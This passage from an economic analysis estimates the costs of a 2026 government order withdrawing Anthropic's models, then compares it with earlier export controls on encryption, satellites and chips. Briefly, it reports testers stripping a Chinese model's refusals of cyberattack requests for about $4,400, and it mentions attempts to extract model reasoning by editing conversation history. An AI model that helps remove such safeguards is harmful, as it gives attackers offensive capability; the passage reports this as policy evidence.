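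A ban on everything Anthropic sells would cost more than any of these freezes. At 47 per cent growth, Anthropic would lose the full $61.7 billion over two quarters without sales.

### Why a delay is expensive

A three-month delay takes a larger share of lifetime revenue from an AI model than from a toll bridge. The bridge can collect tolls for perhaps fifty years, but the model earns money for a much shorter time because competitors soon offer the same abilities at a lower price.

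*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $100 today would cost about $53 in three months and less than $8 in a year. Some costs have fallen even faster. The cost of scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

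A model whose monthly income fell at Epoch's average rate from launch would earn about 47 per cent of its lifetime income in the first three months. If a government blocked the launch for those three months, the seller couldn't make up the loss by selling the model for longer, because competitors would have kept improving their models in the meantime.

Income from real models probably lasts longer than this. When prices fall, customers often use more tokens, and the seller's own costs fall too. Sellers also release better models instead of just cutting the price of old ones. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 costs only 20 per cent less per token than Fable 5 did at launch five months earlier. However, a customer who needed only Fable 5's abilities could probably get them for less elsewhere.

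Contractual discounts and price cuts on new models took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters, Nolan reports. A seller can make up for lower prices if usage grows fast enough, but usage can't grow that fast while the seller's newest model is off the market.

A delay costs a company less when its competitors are delayed too. The June order applied only to Anthropic. If a review delayed every American frontier model for 30 days, the companies would mostly keep their positions relative to one another, though they would still have to pay for their computing while they waited.

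### Companies with other sources of income

Google can withstand a restriction more easily than Anthropic or OpenAI. It makes most of its money from advertising, and it trains and runs its Gemini models on its own chips in its own data centres. If the government stopped Google from selling access to Gemini, it could pay for the next version out of its other income. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta also have large businesses that don't depend on selling their own models.

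Google's advantage depends on what the restriction covers. Google builds Gemini into its search engine, office software, Android phones and Chrome browser. A ban on API access would not affect those products, but a ban on offering the model to the public in any form could force Google to change some of its most important ones. Google's shareholders might also object to paying for models that the company can't sell.

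Google benefits from sales of Claude, which competes with its own Gemini models. It has invested in Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion on hosting from Google. A restriction on Claude might send customers to Gemini, but it might also leave Anthropic less able to pay for that hosting.

OpenAI is in a different position from both. Under the same assumptions of 30 and 50 per cent, a three-month restriction in the first quarter of 2026 would have reduced its revenue by about $0.9 billion, adding at most about 12 per cent to an operating loss of roughly $7 billion. OpenAI already depended on investors to cover most of its costs, so a restriction would have hurt it mainly by making them less willing to keep funding it.

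## What customers and competitors do when a model is withdrawn

A customer who loses access to a model can switch to the seller's older model or a competitor's, run an open-weight model, evade the restriction, or do without. The choice affects how much money the seller loses and whether the restriction keeps anyone from obtaining a dangerous capability.

Suppose a business is running a $10,000 job on Claude Fable 5, at its launch price, when the government stops sales of the model. The rough outcomes below assume that every alternative would use the same number of tokens.

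| Customer's choice | Anthropic's revenue from the job | Effect on the restriction's purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Use Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 | About $5,000 | Succeeds if the older model lacks the dangerous ability |
| Move to a rival's model | Nothing | Fails if the rival's model has the same ability |
| Run an open-weight model | Nothing | Fails if the model has the same ability, and the user can strip out its safeguards |
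| Get round the block | Up to $10,000 | Fails for this user |
| Do without | Nothing | Succeeds, but the customer loses the most |

Someone who wants a contract summarised can use almost any recent model, while an attacker may need the specific ability that worried the government. A restriction therefore works best when customers can switch to many other models for ordinary work but attackers can't find the dangerous ability elsewhere. Under the June order, attackers could still find it elsewhere if Anthropic's tests correctly showed that eight other models could reproduce the exploit in Amazon's report.

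Users can get around a block only if the model is still running for somebody. A user in a blocked country can connect through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes the connection appear to come from elsewhere. VPNs did not help in June 2026, because Anthropic had switched the models off for everyone. Under a narrower order that left access open for Americans, foreigners could use VPNs to try to reach the models.

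Rivals may lack the computing capacity to serve everyone who wants to switch. AI companies contract for computing many months ahead, so a rival that suddenly gained a large share of Anthropic's customers might have to ration access or raise prices. OpenAI was also badly placed to win Fable 5's users in June because its newest model, GPT-5.6, did not go on general sale until 9 July.

### Where the money went in summer 2026

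There is little public evidence of where Fable 5's users went on the night of 12 June. The best clues come from business spending after the model returned. *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026) reproduces July figures from Ramp, a corporate card company with billing data from 70,000 businesses. Fable 5 accounted for 8.0 per cent of those businesses' spending on Anthropic's models, and Opus 4.8 for 28.0 per cent. Even Sonnet 4.6, an older and cheaper model, slightly outsold Fable 5.

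The ten models on Ramp's list account for only 63 per cent of the spending. If the rest can't be assigned to any model, Fable 5's share of the identifiable part was about 13 per cent. Both this figure and its share of all spending are close to the 10 per cent share that gives a cost of about $115 million for the June order. Most businesses evidently had work that an older model could do, and preferred to pay less for it. Some may also have avoided Fable 5 because the government had already withdrawn it once, but billing data can't show whether they did.

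Customers do not seem to have left Anthropic in large numbers. Willison cites Financial Times figures showing that its annualised revenue rose by 38 per cent between May and July, a period that included the shutdown. The same report put OpenAI's annualised revenue at over $40 billion in August, up 35 per cent since the start of July, and attributed the growth to the launch of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's customers were apparently willing to wait the extra 13 days for the model.

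Usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach models from dozens of companies through one API, shifted towards open-weight models over a longer period. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), these models handled 31 per cent of its tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78 per cent in the week of 23 November 2026. Closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending. These shares imply that in November customers paid roughly eight to ten times as much for the average closed-model token as for the average open-weight token.

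The June order can't explain much of this shift. Open-weight models improved a great deal during the year, and customers increasingly ran AI agents, which benefit from cheap tokens because they reread their own work dozens or hundreds of times. OpenRouter attributes 79 per cent of November's tokens to agents. Its customers can also switch models unusually easily, often by changing a name in their software, while a hospital that has spent months testing one model can't.

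### Italy's ChatGPT ban in 2023

The only careful studies of what happens when a government suddenly blocks a popular AI product are about Italy. The country's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT from 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and let it return at the end of the month. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the ban as a natural experiment, and their first results showed large effects.

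In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) followed about 8,200 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They measured how Italians' activity changed after the ban and subtracted the change among Austrian and French users over the same days. This difference-in-differences method removes the effects of anything that affected all three countries equally. Their preferred measure was whether a user published a release, a finished version of a program for others to download.

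Releases by Italian users fell by about 50 per cent in the first two business days of the ban and then recovered. The fall appeared only among users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile. On an average day only 2.4 per cent of these users published a release, and the ban reduced that figure by 1.2 percentage points. The sample had about 960 such users in Italy, so the fall amounts to roughly a dozen fewer people publishing a release each day. Broader measures of the same users' output did not change significantly.

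Many Italians looked for a way round the ban. On the first working day of the ban, Google's index of searches about VPNs, which has a scale of 100, was 52 points higher than Kreitmeir and Raschky expected from trends in other EU countries. Over the week, about 9 per cent more people than expected used Tor bridges, which are unlisted entry points to a network that hides a user's location. The two economists concluded that programmers had probably lost time setting up these tools. Neither measure shows how many people got back into ChatGPT.

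A year later the same economists replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which reached a very different conclusion. They studied more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison group and compared the four working days before the ban with the four after it. They found no significant effect on overall output, but Italians became about a third less likely to close an issue, which usually means fixing a bug or dealing with a request.

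Less experienced programmers, those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two business days, and project owners accepted more of their changes. The rise in output was only borderline significant on two of the three measures, but the evidence for better quality was stronger. This may be because ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code that they couldn't recognise as faulty. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a study in which 52 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong. They acknowledge that ChatGPT may also simply have been a distraction.

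The 50 per cent figure should therefore not be used to estimate the losses from a ban. The later result isn't a good guide to 2026 either. In 2023 programmers used ChatGPT for short questions and could keep using GitHub Copilot, a separate coding assistant, during the ban. A company whose agents now write code for days at a time would lose much more if its model disappeared, and its beginners would be less likely to gain. The evidence on circumvention probably applies better to 2026. It also suggests that a ban shuts out employees whose employers prohibit VPNs and Tor on their devices, as many do, while attackers face no such restriction.

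Investors seem to have reacted more strongly than programmers. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that shares in Italian firms with high exposure to generative AI fell about 9 per cent during the ban relative to those of less exposed firms. The investment firm Mirova's summary of the study, also titled *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, gives the figure as 8.7 per cent and describes a comparison with matched firms elsewhere in Europe. Smaller and newer companies lost more. In Olin Business School's *A cautionary tale* (2023), Bertomeu argued that generative AI had been helping such firms compete with much larger ones because it was cheap and easy to adopt.

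A loss of 9 per cent is too large to be the cost of one month without a chatbot. If a company is worth 15 times its annual profit, earning nothing for a month would reduce its value by only about 0.6 per cent. Investors may have feared that the ban would last, or that other European countries would copy it. The exposed firms may also have fallen for an unrelated reason that the matching did not account for.

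The study also found that, under the ban, analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same firms, and the gap between buying and selling prices for shares widened. The published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), also reports that forecasts became less accurate and that share prices reacted more strongly to earnings announcements. Some of the market's reaction to the ban may therefore have come from investors having less information, as well as from companies losing a useful tool.

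### Why customers may turn to Chinese models

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. In a recent independent ranking, the top American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models, and Chinese models made up 41 per cent of the past year's downloads from the leading repository. Both figures come from an investigation by the Republican chairmen of two House committees. Their joint report, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) posted on 20 November, found that American companies were adopting these models because they are cheap, customisable and competitive with leading American systems.

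A restriction on American sellers gives customers another reason to use Chinese models. A company can keep running a model it has downloaded from Alibaba whatever the American or Chinese government decides, but it can use Claude only while Anthropic is allowed to serve it. The June order made this difference obvious to foreign buyers in particular. But the House investigation began in April, so the American companies it examined had reasons to use Chinese models before the order.

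Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives details of the three case studies:

- Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on computers in the United States. One is part of an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls.
- Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, built its own flagship model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned of this only when an independent developer recognised the underlying model.
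- DoorDash has put 25 Chinese model families to more than trivial use, which it defines as spending at least $5,000 on running them.

Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid any Chinese developer. A customer who leaves Anthropic for Qwen therefore may not add to Alibaba's revenue, though Anthropic still loses the sale. The Chinese developer gains influence and perhaps a paying customer later. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that some newer licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Such restrictions could cut customers off from future versions, but not from the copies they already have.

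The chairmen's 12 recommendations include keeping Chinese models out of government systems and federal contractors' work, with limited waivers, and out of the riskiest jobs in critical infrastructure. The chairmen also want a standard for recording where a model came from, an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product, and a programme to build American open-weight models (Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Under these proposals, Airbnb could apparently keep using Qwen for customer support unless the work fell under a federal contract.

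As of mid-October, the US government had not imposed a blanket ban on Chinese open-weight models or put their leading developers on its trade blacklist over allegations that they copied American models (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Congress was considering a bill to promote American open-weight models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

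The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) considers whether American firms had to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. Federal contractors would lose both options if the government restricted the best American models and barred the Chinese ones before good American open-weight models existed.

### What a government can control after publication

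Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't switch the model off, repair its safeguards or count its users. Anyone who has a copy can modify it, rename it and build it into another product. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints.

American officials can intervene earliest when a model is being trained. They can't stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model, but they can limit its access to advanced chips, as the November 2026 rule on remote data centres tries to do. They can also make it harder to distil a stronger model, which means training a new model on its answers. American security agencies have accused six leading Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Zhou reports that Anthropic responded in October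 with technical defences, including one that stops users from editing a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning.

One possible benefit of a sales restriction is that competitors can't distil a model that nobody outside the company can use. Barring only Chinese customers would be less effective, because Chinese developers reportedly used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to get access.

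Even after a model is published, running the largest ones takes expensive computers, which most businesses rent. The government could pressure American cloud companies and download sites to stop offering a model, or bar particular buyers from using it. These measures would work fairly well on a company like Airbnb, which has lawyers and a reputation to protect, but would do little to stop someone who already has a copy and access to computers abroad.

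In September 2026, an American frontier developer reported that a model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack exploits by itself about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general sale five months earlier (House Homeland Security Committee). The Zhipu model initially refused about 95 per cent of harmful requests. Bot Mutiny reports that testers reduced this to between 3 and 6 per cent for an estimated $4,400.

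Holding back Mythos Preview therefore gave defenders about five months before anyone could download a comparable model for this kind of work. That is a little less than the 6 to 12 months Anthropic expected competitors to need, and less than the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed the American frontier on average since 2023, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Mahmood (2026) cited in testimony to Congress. A longer restriction would have kept the American model from ordinary customers, while attackers could have downloaded the comparable one.

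### Allied countries look for alternatives

After a model is withdrawn, foreign governments have to plan for the next withdrawal. RUSI warned soon after the order was issued that the order would encourage countries to develop their own models. The European Commission had just announced a Technological Sovereignty Package, which includes support for European AI tools and a proposed law to expand cloud and AI infrastructure. In Britain, a group including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced plans for what they called the country's first fully sovereign frontier model.

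The order probably didn't cause these projects, since plans of this size take more than a few days to prepare. Similar efforts existed elsewhere, including Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America that Chile's president announced in February 2026, and regional or national models in South-East Asia, India, Africa and the Middle East. But the order gave supporters of such projects a much better argument for funding, because allies had lost an American model overnight.

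Building a national equivalent of Mythos 5 would be very expensive. Anthropic spent an estimated $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, and a country that matched this would still have to pay for the next model a few months later. RUSI doubts that countries can achieve full independence. A weaker national model may still be worthwhile for government records or a local language, but it wouldn't replace Mythos 5 for a security team.

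Adapting an open-weight model is far cheaper than training a new one. Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, and the Chinese technology company Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America. A government that adapts a Chinese model protects itself against an American order but relies on a Chinese developer for improvements.

American companies have an interest in reassuring these customers. After President Trump announced sweeping tariffs in April 2025, Microsoft promised European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services there. This promise has some value, but it wouldn't have kept Fable 5 running in June, because the shutdown came within hours and ended before any court had ruled.

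A more modest precaution is to keep a second supplier ready. This takes some testing and engineering but not a national AI programme. The original seller loses only part of the customer's business, although it may never get that part back once the customer finds the cheaper model good enough.

### Work that has no close substitute

Customers' spending is the best evidence that frontier models are harder to replace than the argument so far suggests. Closed models took nearly three-quarters of spending on OpenRouter, even though its customers could switch easily and closed-model tokens cost eight times as much as open-weight ones. Some of that spending may reflect habit or distrust of Chinese developers. But customers who watch their costs would hardly pay so much more for so much of their work if the cheaper models did it equally well.

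The difference is probably largest on long jobs. A slightly weaker model may write a good email just as often as a stronger one, but small differences in reliability add up when an agent must complete hundreds of steps. If one model gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time and another 99 per cent, and a single mistake ruins the job, the first will finish a 200-step job about 82 per cent of the time and the second about 13 per cent. Real agents can catch some of their mistakes, so the true gap is smaller than in this invented example. Still, a customer with a long job might have no adequate substitute for the restricted model, even if the two models score similarly on a benchmark index.

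Cyber defence is the clearest case of customers having no substitute. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, its partners had no comparable alternative. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which came close on one test of cyberattack skills, went on general sale three months later, and Zhipu's model followed in September. A bank that lost access to Mythos Preview in May would have missed some flaws in the meantime.

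Even a good substitute can take time to install. DoorDash told the House investigators that it could switch most of its uses of Chinese models to other models almost immediately, but that replacing one embedded in a larger system could take up to six months (Bot Mutiny). The June restriction lasted 18 days, so a company that needed months to replace the withdrawn model would have had little choice but to wait for its return.

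## What earlier export controls on technology cost

The June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, too short to show how a long restriction affects a seller. The United States has restricted foreign sales of encryption software, commercial satellites and advanced chips for years at a time, and people have tried to measure the losses in each case. Their estimates vary widely, and some of the largest are among the least well supported.

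### Encryption software in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits (ones and zeros), and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for 1990s computers to search. A 56-bit key has about 65,000 times as many.

In the early 1990s the State Department treated most strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. From 1992 companies could sell mass-market software abroad under looser Commerce Department rules if they limited its encryption keys to 40 bits. Banks and the foreign branches of American companies could usually get stronger products, and no law limited the strength of encryption sold in the United States. Officials wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption because it makes foreign communications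 harder for intelligence agencies to read, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

Industry groups forecast large losses from export controls on encryption. In 1993 the Business Software Alliance estimated that the controls put $6 billion to $9 billion of American companies' revenue at risk. Two years later the Computer Systems Policy Project, a group of 13 large technology companies including IBM and AT&T, estimated that they would endanger $3 billion to $6 billion of encryption sales in 2000, plus $30 billion to $60 billion of sales of associated computer systems. *Encryption sales ban costs U.S. $60 billion* (1996), a newspaper brief reposted to the Cypherpunks mailing list, presented the top of that range as an actual cost.

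The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, found such figures hard to use because a "lost sale" is difficult to define. A foreign customer who never invites an American company to bid may be avoiding export rules, or may just think American products are too expensive. It is also unclear how much of a product's price to count. Lotus Notes, a program for office teamwork, could not have competed without encryption, but customers bought it for its teamwork features. The council could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. Its estimates ranged from several hundred million dollars a year to many tens of billions.

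A later forecast from outside the industry was not obviously better. The Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank, calculated that the government's encryption policy would cost at least $35 billion over five years (Gillogly (1998), in *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B*). Its upper estimate for the export controls was $96 billion, or $140 billion if the government also required key escrow, a system in which a third party keeps a spare key (McCullagh (1998), in *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs*). On these upper estimates, escrow alone would have cost nearly $9 billion a year, whereas the Congressional Budget Office had put it at $200 million to $2 billion.

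Even an accurate count of lost sales would overstate the cost to the country. *Export Controls* (Elwell, 2000), an analysis for Congress, explains that the workers and machines that would have made the lost exports can make something else, though less profitably. It puts the national cost at 5 to 35 per cent of lost exports. A 1995 study had estimated that American export controls prevented $10 billion to $40 billion of exports, which gives a national cost of $0.5 billion to $14 billion, most likely $2 billion to $4 billion. Elwell borrowed the percentages from research on other trade policies and left out any lasting damage to innovation because the evidence for it was too uncertain.

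The clearest measured effect of the encryption controls was weaker security in American products. American information technology companies made about half their sales abroad, and supporting two versions of a program was expensive, so many sold the version with weak encryption everywhere. Netscape offered a web browser with strong encryption in American shops, but most Americans downloaded the weaker export version because it was more convenient. The National Research Council concluded that the controls had weakened many products inside the United States, where the controls did not legally apply.

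Foreign companies sold some of the encryption that American companies could not export. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson et al., 1999) counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 used strong encryption. Brokat, a German company, offered stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers and took half of the European internet banking market within about four years. Encryption provided no more than a tenth of Brokat's revenue, so American companies had lost sales of other software too.

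Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned for looser rules, paid for part of that research. A count of products also doesn't show how many copies each one sold. The Commerce Department and the National Security Agency found in a 1996 study that American software still dominated world markets.

### The court cases and the end of the encryption limits

Several programmers and academics argued that computer code is speech, and that requiring a licence to publish it violated the First Amendment. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes three cases with conflicting results:

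- In *Bernstein*, a federal court in California held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is protected speech. An appeals panel agreed by two votes to one in May 1999, but the full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case.
- In *Karn*, a court in Washington upheld a rule that let the plaintiff export a book of encryption code but not a diskette containing the same code. It reasoned that the government was regulating what the diskette could do, whatever ideas it expressed.
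- In *Junger*, an appeals court held in April 2000 that source code is protected speech, but left open whether national security could outweigh that protection.

The government changed the rules before the courts finally decided any of these cases. It had been loosening its controls since 1996, when it moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department and allowed exports with 56-bit keys if the manufacturer promised to build in a way to recover them. In 1998 it dropped that requirement. In September 1999 it announced that companies could export encryption with keys of any length to most customers after a technical review, and the new rules took effect in January 2000.

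Political pressure probably did more than any estimate of lost sales to get the encryption controls relaxed. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* recounts that industry and privacy groups had lobbied Congress together. In the House, 258 members, well over half, had sponsored a bill to relax the controls. The growth of online shopping had also made strong encryption a routine need for businesses. Bernstein then got permission to post his code online, much as Legion LegalTech got Fable 5 back before a judge could rule on the June 2026 order.

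### Commercial satellites after 1999

In the mid-1990s two Chinese rockets carrying American-built satellites failed. Congress later suspected that the American companies Hughes and Loral had helped China's missile programme by taking part in the investigations. A 1998 law moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's export rules to the State Department's stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons. The change took effect in March 1999 and lasted until November 2014.

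The American share of the world market fell sharply, but estimates of the drop vary. A 2007 study led by the Air Force Research Laboratory put the share at 63 per cent in 1996–1998 and 41 per cent in 2002–2005. The Space Review says it fell from 83 to 50 per cent, and Breaking Defense cites a fall from about 70 per cent to under 30 per cent by 2008. As early as December 2000, the Los Angeles Times (2000) reported that some of the law's strongest supporters thought Congress might have gone too far.

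The 202 companies that responded to the Air Force study reported $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales from 2003 to 2006, or about $0.6 billion a year. This was about 17 per cent of American space companies' foreign sales but only 1 per cent of their total revenue. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, estimated a loss of $21 billion in satellite manufacturing from 1999 to 2009, or about $2 billion a year. Both figures come from an industry that wanted the rules relaxed.

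*The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, 2020) makes the best case that people blamed the rules for too much. The American share recovered to 69 per cent in 2013, while the rules were still in force. The earlier fall coincided with the dot-com crash and the 2001 recession, and several American space companies, including Iridium and Globalstar, went bankrupt around that time. Europe and China were also building up their own space industries for military and economic reasons. Satellite Today (2008) adds that American companies had weakened their own industrial base by outsourcing and moving work abroad.

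The rules are also unlikely to have caused the early decline, because of the timing. The industry's figures count a satellite's revenue in the year it is launched, usually at least three years after the customer orders it. The Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* reported that the American share fell by 30 percentage points in 2000, to 45 per cent. If that study counted revenue in the usual way, most of the satellites in its figures for 2000 had been ordered before the rules changed. The new licences might have delayed some launches, but they could hardly have caused American makers to lose the original orders.

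European manufacturers tried to profit from the American export rules. In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began advertising "ITAR-free" satellites, which supposedly contained no American parts that needed a licence. The first one flew on a Chinese rocket in April 2005, six years after the rules changed. The State Department later discovered that the most profitable model had contained controlled American parts for which suppliers had failed to get licences. By 2013 the manufacturer had given up the line.

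William Reinsch, a former official in charge of export controls, said in 2011 that the market share was "permanently lost" (Satellite Today's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011)). He was wrong about the world market, since customers had probably already ordered many of the satellites behind the 2013 recovery. Hoffner concedes, though, that the American share might have been even higher without the rules. Reinsch was largely right about China, because Chinese operators stopped buying American satellites after 1999 and the 2014 reform kept the ban on selling to them.

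### Chips and the New York Fed study

The United States has restricted sales to particular Chinese companies for decades, and in October 2022 it added broad limits on sales of advanced chips to all of China. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, provides the most careful estimate of what such controls cost American suppliers. Its share-price results cover the Commerce Department's additions of Chinese companies to its control lists between 2010 and 2022, so they don't measure the effect of the 2022 chip limits.

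The researchers identified 156 American companies that supplied the listed Chinese firms. They estimated how each supplier's shares would normally have moved with the market and subtracted that from the actual movement around the announcement. The shares fell 2.5 per cent more than expected within 20 days. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and the group lost about $130 billion.

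The study then compared suppliers that had listed customers with similar American exporters that had none. Over the next three years, the suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 per cent and their employment by 6.6 per cent relative to the other exporters. Banks lent them less and charged them more. The suppliers found no replacement customers in the United States or allied countries. They also ended 50 to 75 per cent more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on the lists, perhaps because they feared that these customers would resell the goods or be listed themselves.

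The listed Chinese companies adapted better. They replaced their American suppliers with Chinese ones and bought more from their existing suppliers in other countries. The Dutch company ASML, for example, kept selling them chipmaking machines for years, until the Dutch government restricted those exports too.

The $130 billion figure is less reliable than the other results. It is the average loss multiplied by 156, so a few very large companies may account for much of it. Share prices also reflect fears of future controls that may never be imposed. The revenue and employment results exclude 17 suppliers whose shares reacted more strongly to a later listing than to the first, which could make the effects look larger. The paper reports that including them gave similar but noisier results.

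Critics of chip controls fear a "death spiral" in which lower sales lead to less investment, worse products and still lower sales. *Collateral Damage*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, takes this risk seriously because China bought 31.4 per cent of the world's semiconductors in 2022 and American firms supplied over half of that market. But it notes that affected suppliers in the New York Fed study did not significantly cut capital spending. This is reassuring about investment in factories and equipment, but capital spending excludes most research.

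### Nvidia's losses and the revenue-sharing deals

Nvidia designed its H20 chip to be weak enough to sell in China under US export limits. In April 2025 the US government told the company that it needed a licence to sell the H20 there. Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for unsold chips and supplies it had promised to buy. The actual charge was lower, at $4.5 billion, because Nvidia could reuse some materials. The company also lost $2.5 billion in sales that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion in the next.

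These figures are better evidence than most industry forecasts because Nvidia recorded the charge in its accounts. Only weeks earlier, though, the company had overestimated the charge by as much as $1 billion. It later recovered a little more by selling about $650 million of H20 chips to a customer outside China.

The government then began to offer permission to sell in China in exchange for a share of the revenue. In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales there, and in December President Trump said the company could sell the more powerful H200 for a 25 per cent share. BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026) reports closed-door testimony by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, that the administration had once proposed 50 per cent. Huang suggested 15 per cent and eventually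 accepted 25.

The government routed the chips through the United States so that it could collect its 25 per cent as a tariff (Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026)). It may have done this because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

A licence did not guarantee a sale. The Commerce Department approved nearly 580,000 H200 chips for Chinese buyers, but deliveries were still negligible in July 2026 (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*) because Beijing was also controlling the flow. Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in Nvidia's latest quarter (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). The US government's share would be about $600 million.

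On 17 November 2026 Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping US-approved AI chips to China and had left Chinese data centres out of its forecast. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent (The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)). Huang had resigned the week before the announcement, and the Commerce Department had tightened its rules on chips in foreign data centres the day before it.

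Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose by 103 per cent over the year despite the export controls (Tao and Chi (2026), in *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel*). Revenue had been $57 billion in the same quarter of 2025, so the $2.4 billion from China was only about 2 per cent of the new total. Nvidia might have earned much more with free access to China, but other customers were buying nearly every chip it could make.

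### How AI models compare

| | Encryption software | Satellites | Advanced chips | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign substitutes | 656 products by 1997 | First "ITAR-free" launch after six years | New Chinese suppliers within three years | Some at once; an open-weight match for Mythos Preview's cyber skills in five months |
| Enforcement | Weak, because software is easy to copy | Strong for whole satellites, weaker for parts | Mixed, because buyers can smuggle chips or rent them abroad | Strong while the seller keeps the weights, very weak after their release |
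| Dependence on foreign sales | About half of US technology companies' sales | Roughly 6% of US space companies' revenue | Chinese firms were 9% of affected suppliers' customers | Each tenth of revenue from abroad is worth about $570 million a month to Anthropic |
| Domestic sales | Open, but often of weaker versions | Open | Open | Closed for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 |

The earlier controls differ most from the order against Anthropic in their effect on domestic sales. Encryption companies, satellite makers and Nvidia could keep selling to Americans, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw its two models from everyone. The older cases therefore understate what a long order of that kind would cost. They would be a better guide if Anthropic could reliably check nationality and cut off only foreigners.

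Under such an order, Anthropic's loss would depend on whether it had other customers waiting. The suppliers in the New York Fed study found no other customers, but Nvidia had plenty. Anthropic was paying extra for short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026, so it could have used the capacity freed by losing foreign customers to serve Americans, or dropped some of the expensive computing. It would have had no unsold stock like Nvidia's H20 chips. But if demand at home weakened, Anthropic would still owe money for computers it didn't need.

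Export restrictions would probably drive away AI customers faster than they drove away satellite buyers, but the AI customers might also come back faster. A satellite order takes years to fill, while a developer can sometimes switch AI models in minutes. Brokat's success is more worrying for American AI companies, because a rival that wins customers by offering one feature that American products lack can then sell them other products. This is most likely where a model is deeply embedded in a customer's software.

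Two side effects of the older controls would probably recur with AI. Companies that fear penalties tend to drop more customers than the law requires, as the chip suppliers did, and to sell one version everywhere, as Netscape largely did. The filter Anthropic added to settle the June dispute blocks some harmless coding requests for all Fable 5 users, including Americans whom export law did not cover.

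The encryption rulings would give AI companies only limited help. The judges who protected source code did so because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Nobody can read model weights for that purpose, and a company that sells API access, such as Anthropic, doesn't publish its weights at all. A developer of open-weight models would have a better argument than Anthropic, but still a weaker one than Bernstein's.

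Elwell's percentages would put the national cost of the earlier example, a three-month restriction that costs Anthropic $2.6 billion, at $130 million to $910 million. But Elwell assumed that domestic buyers gain when exports fall, because more of the product is left for them at a lower price. In June 2026 American buyers lost the product too, so the national cost of an order like that could be well above his range.

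## How a restriction would spread to markets and investment

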